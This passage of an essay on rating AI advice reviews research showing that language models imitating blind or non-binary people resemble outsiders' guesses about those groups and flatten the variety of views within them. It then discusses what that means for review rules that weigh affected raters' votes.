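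Developers should ask raters separate questions about facts, feelings and verdicts. If an AI system advises parents to keep a disabled adult at home, a rater could first say what that arrangement is like in practice, then how it felt or would feel to live under it, and then whether the system should give that advice. A single harm score combines all three answers, and the developer cannot separate them afterward.

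Some affected people cannot answer. Young children cannot judge a practice, and Doris Buck spent most of her life not knowing that surgeons had sterilized her. The developer should list the people it could not ask and say who speaks for them. Each representative should be independent of the developer and understand that the job is to represent someone else's interests.

### Using a model to imitate affected people

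Researchers can try to fill these gaps by telling a language model to answer as a blind person or a non-binary person. Such a rater costs little, never declines, and cannot suffer from reading abuse. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, tested how well these imitations match the people they imitate. They recruited 3,200 people for studies covering 16 identities and compared their answers with those of four models, including GPT-4, in mid-2023.

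Some participants answered as themselves, while others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then checked which set of answers the models' imitations resembled more, using six measures of similarity on each of four models, for 24 comparisons per identity. On the question of what life is like for members of the group, the imitation of a person with impaired vision was significantly closer to outsiders' guesses than to members' own answers in 18 comparisons, and the imitation of a non-binary person was in 16. GPT-4, when asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, wrote about not being able to fully see images of crowds at the border, which is how a sighted person might imagine blindness affects political opinions.

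This probably happens because online text seldom identifies its author's background. A sentence that mentions blind people may well come from someone who can see, and a model trained on such sentences learns how others talk about blind people. Others have spoken for disabled people before. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson note that researchers have blindfolded sighted people instead of asking blind people, and that relatives who sought medical treatment for autistic people have drowned out autistic people who wanted accommodation and less stigma.

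The models did not show this pattern when they rated comments for toxicity, the task closest to a rater's work. But the participants' identities made little difference to the human ratings, so the models had little chance to get such differences wrong. The researchers also asked the rating questions only about race and gender, so the result does not cover disabled people, whose ratings of ableist comments have differed from other people's.

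The other problem they found was flattening, which means that a model's answers vary less than those of real members of the group. Training rewards a model for predicting the most likely text, so it tends to repeat a group's typical answer and lose the less common ones. Making the model's output more random restored some of the variety, but not all of it. Using names associated with a group instead of the group's label made the answers resemble outsiders' guesses less, but did not remove the resemblance.

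Current models may do better, since newer models have replaced all four and Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson limit their claims to models trained mainly to predict online text. A developer could check by comparing the imitations with real members of the group, question by question, but would have to recruit those people. Matching the overall average is not enough, because a model can do that and still misrepresent each group. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a hypothetical example in which 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of another prefer an option, and a model that reverses the two figures still gets the average right. They reviewed work available up to October 2026 and found no study meeting their criteria that tested whether a model covers the range of views within a subgroup.

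Flattening would do the most damage to the review rule. If a model imitated all eight affected raters by giving the group's most common answer each time, a six-to-two split would become eight to zero. For the first answer, the developer would see a unanimous objection, and the weight needed to outvote the others would fall from more than 18 to more than 9. For the answer endorsing the restriction, the two objections would disappear, so nothing would trigger a review.

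Imitations of raters can still help a developer find confusing questions before real raters see them, or guess which comments might need attention. In both cases, affected people judge the answers themselves. They can also report something nobody has written down yet, as did the women who worked out the idea of sexual harassment.
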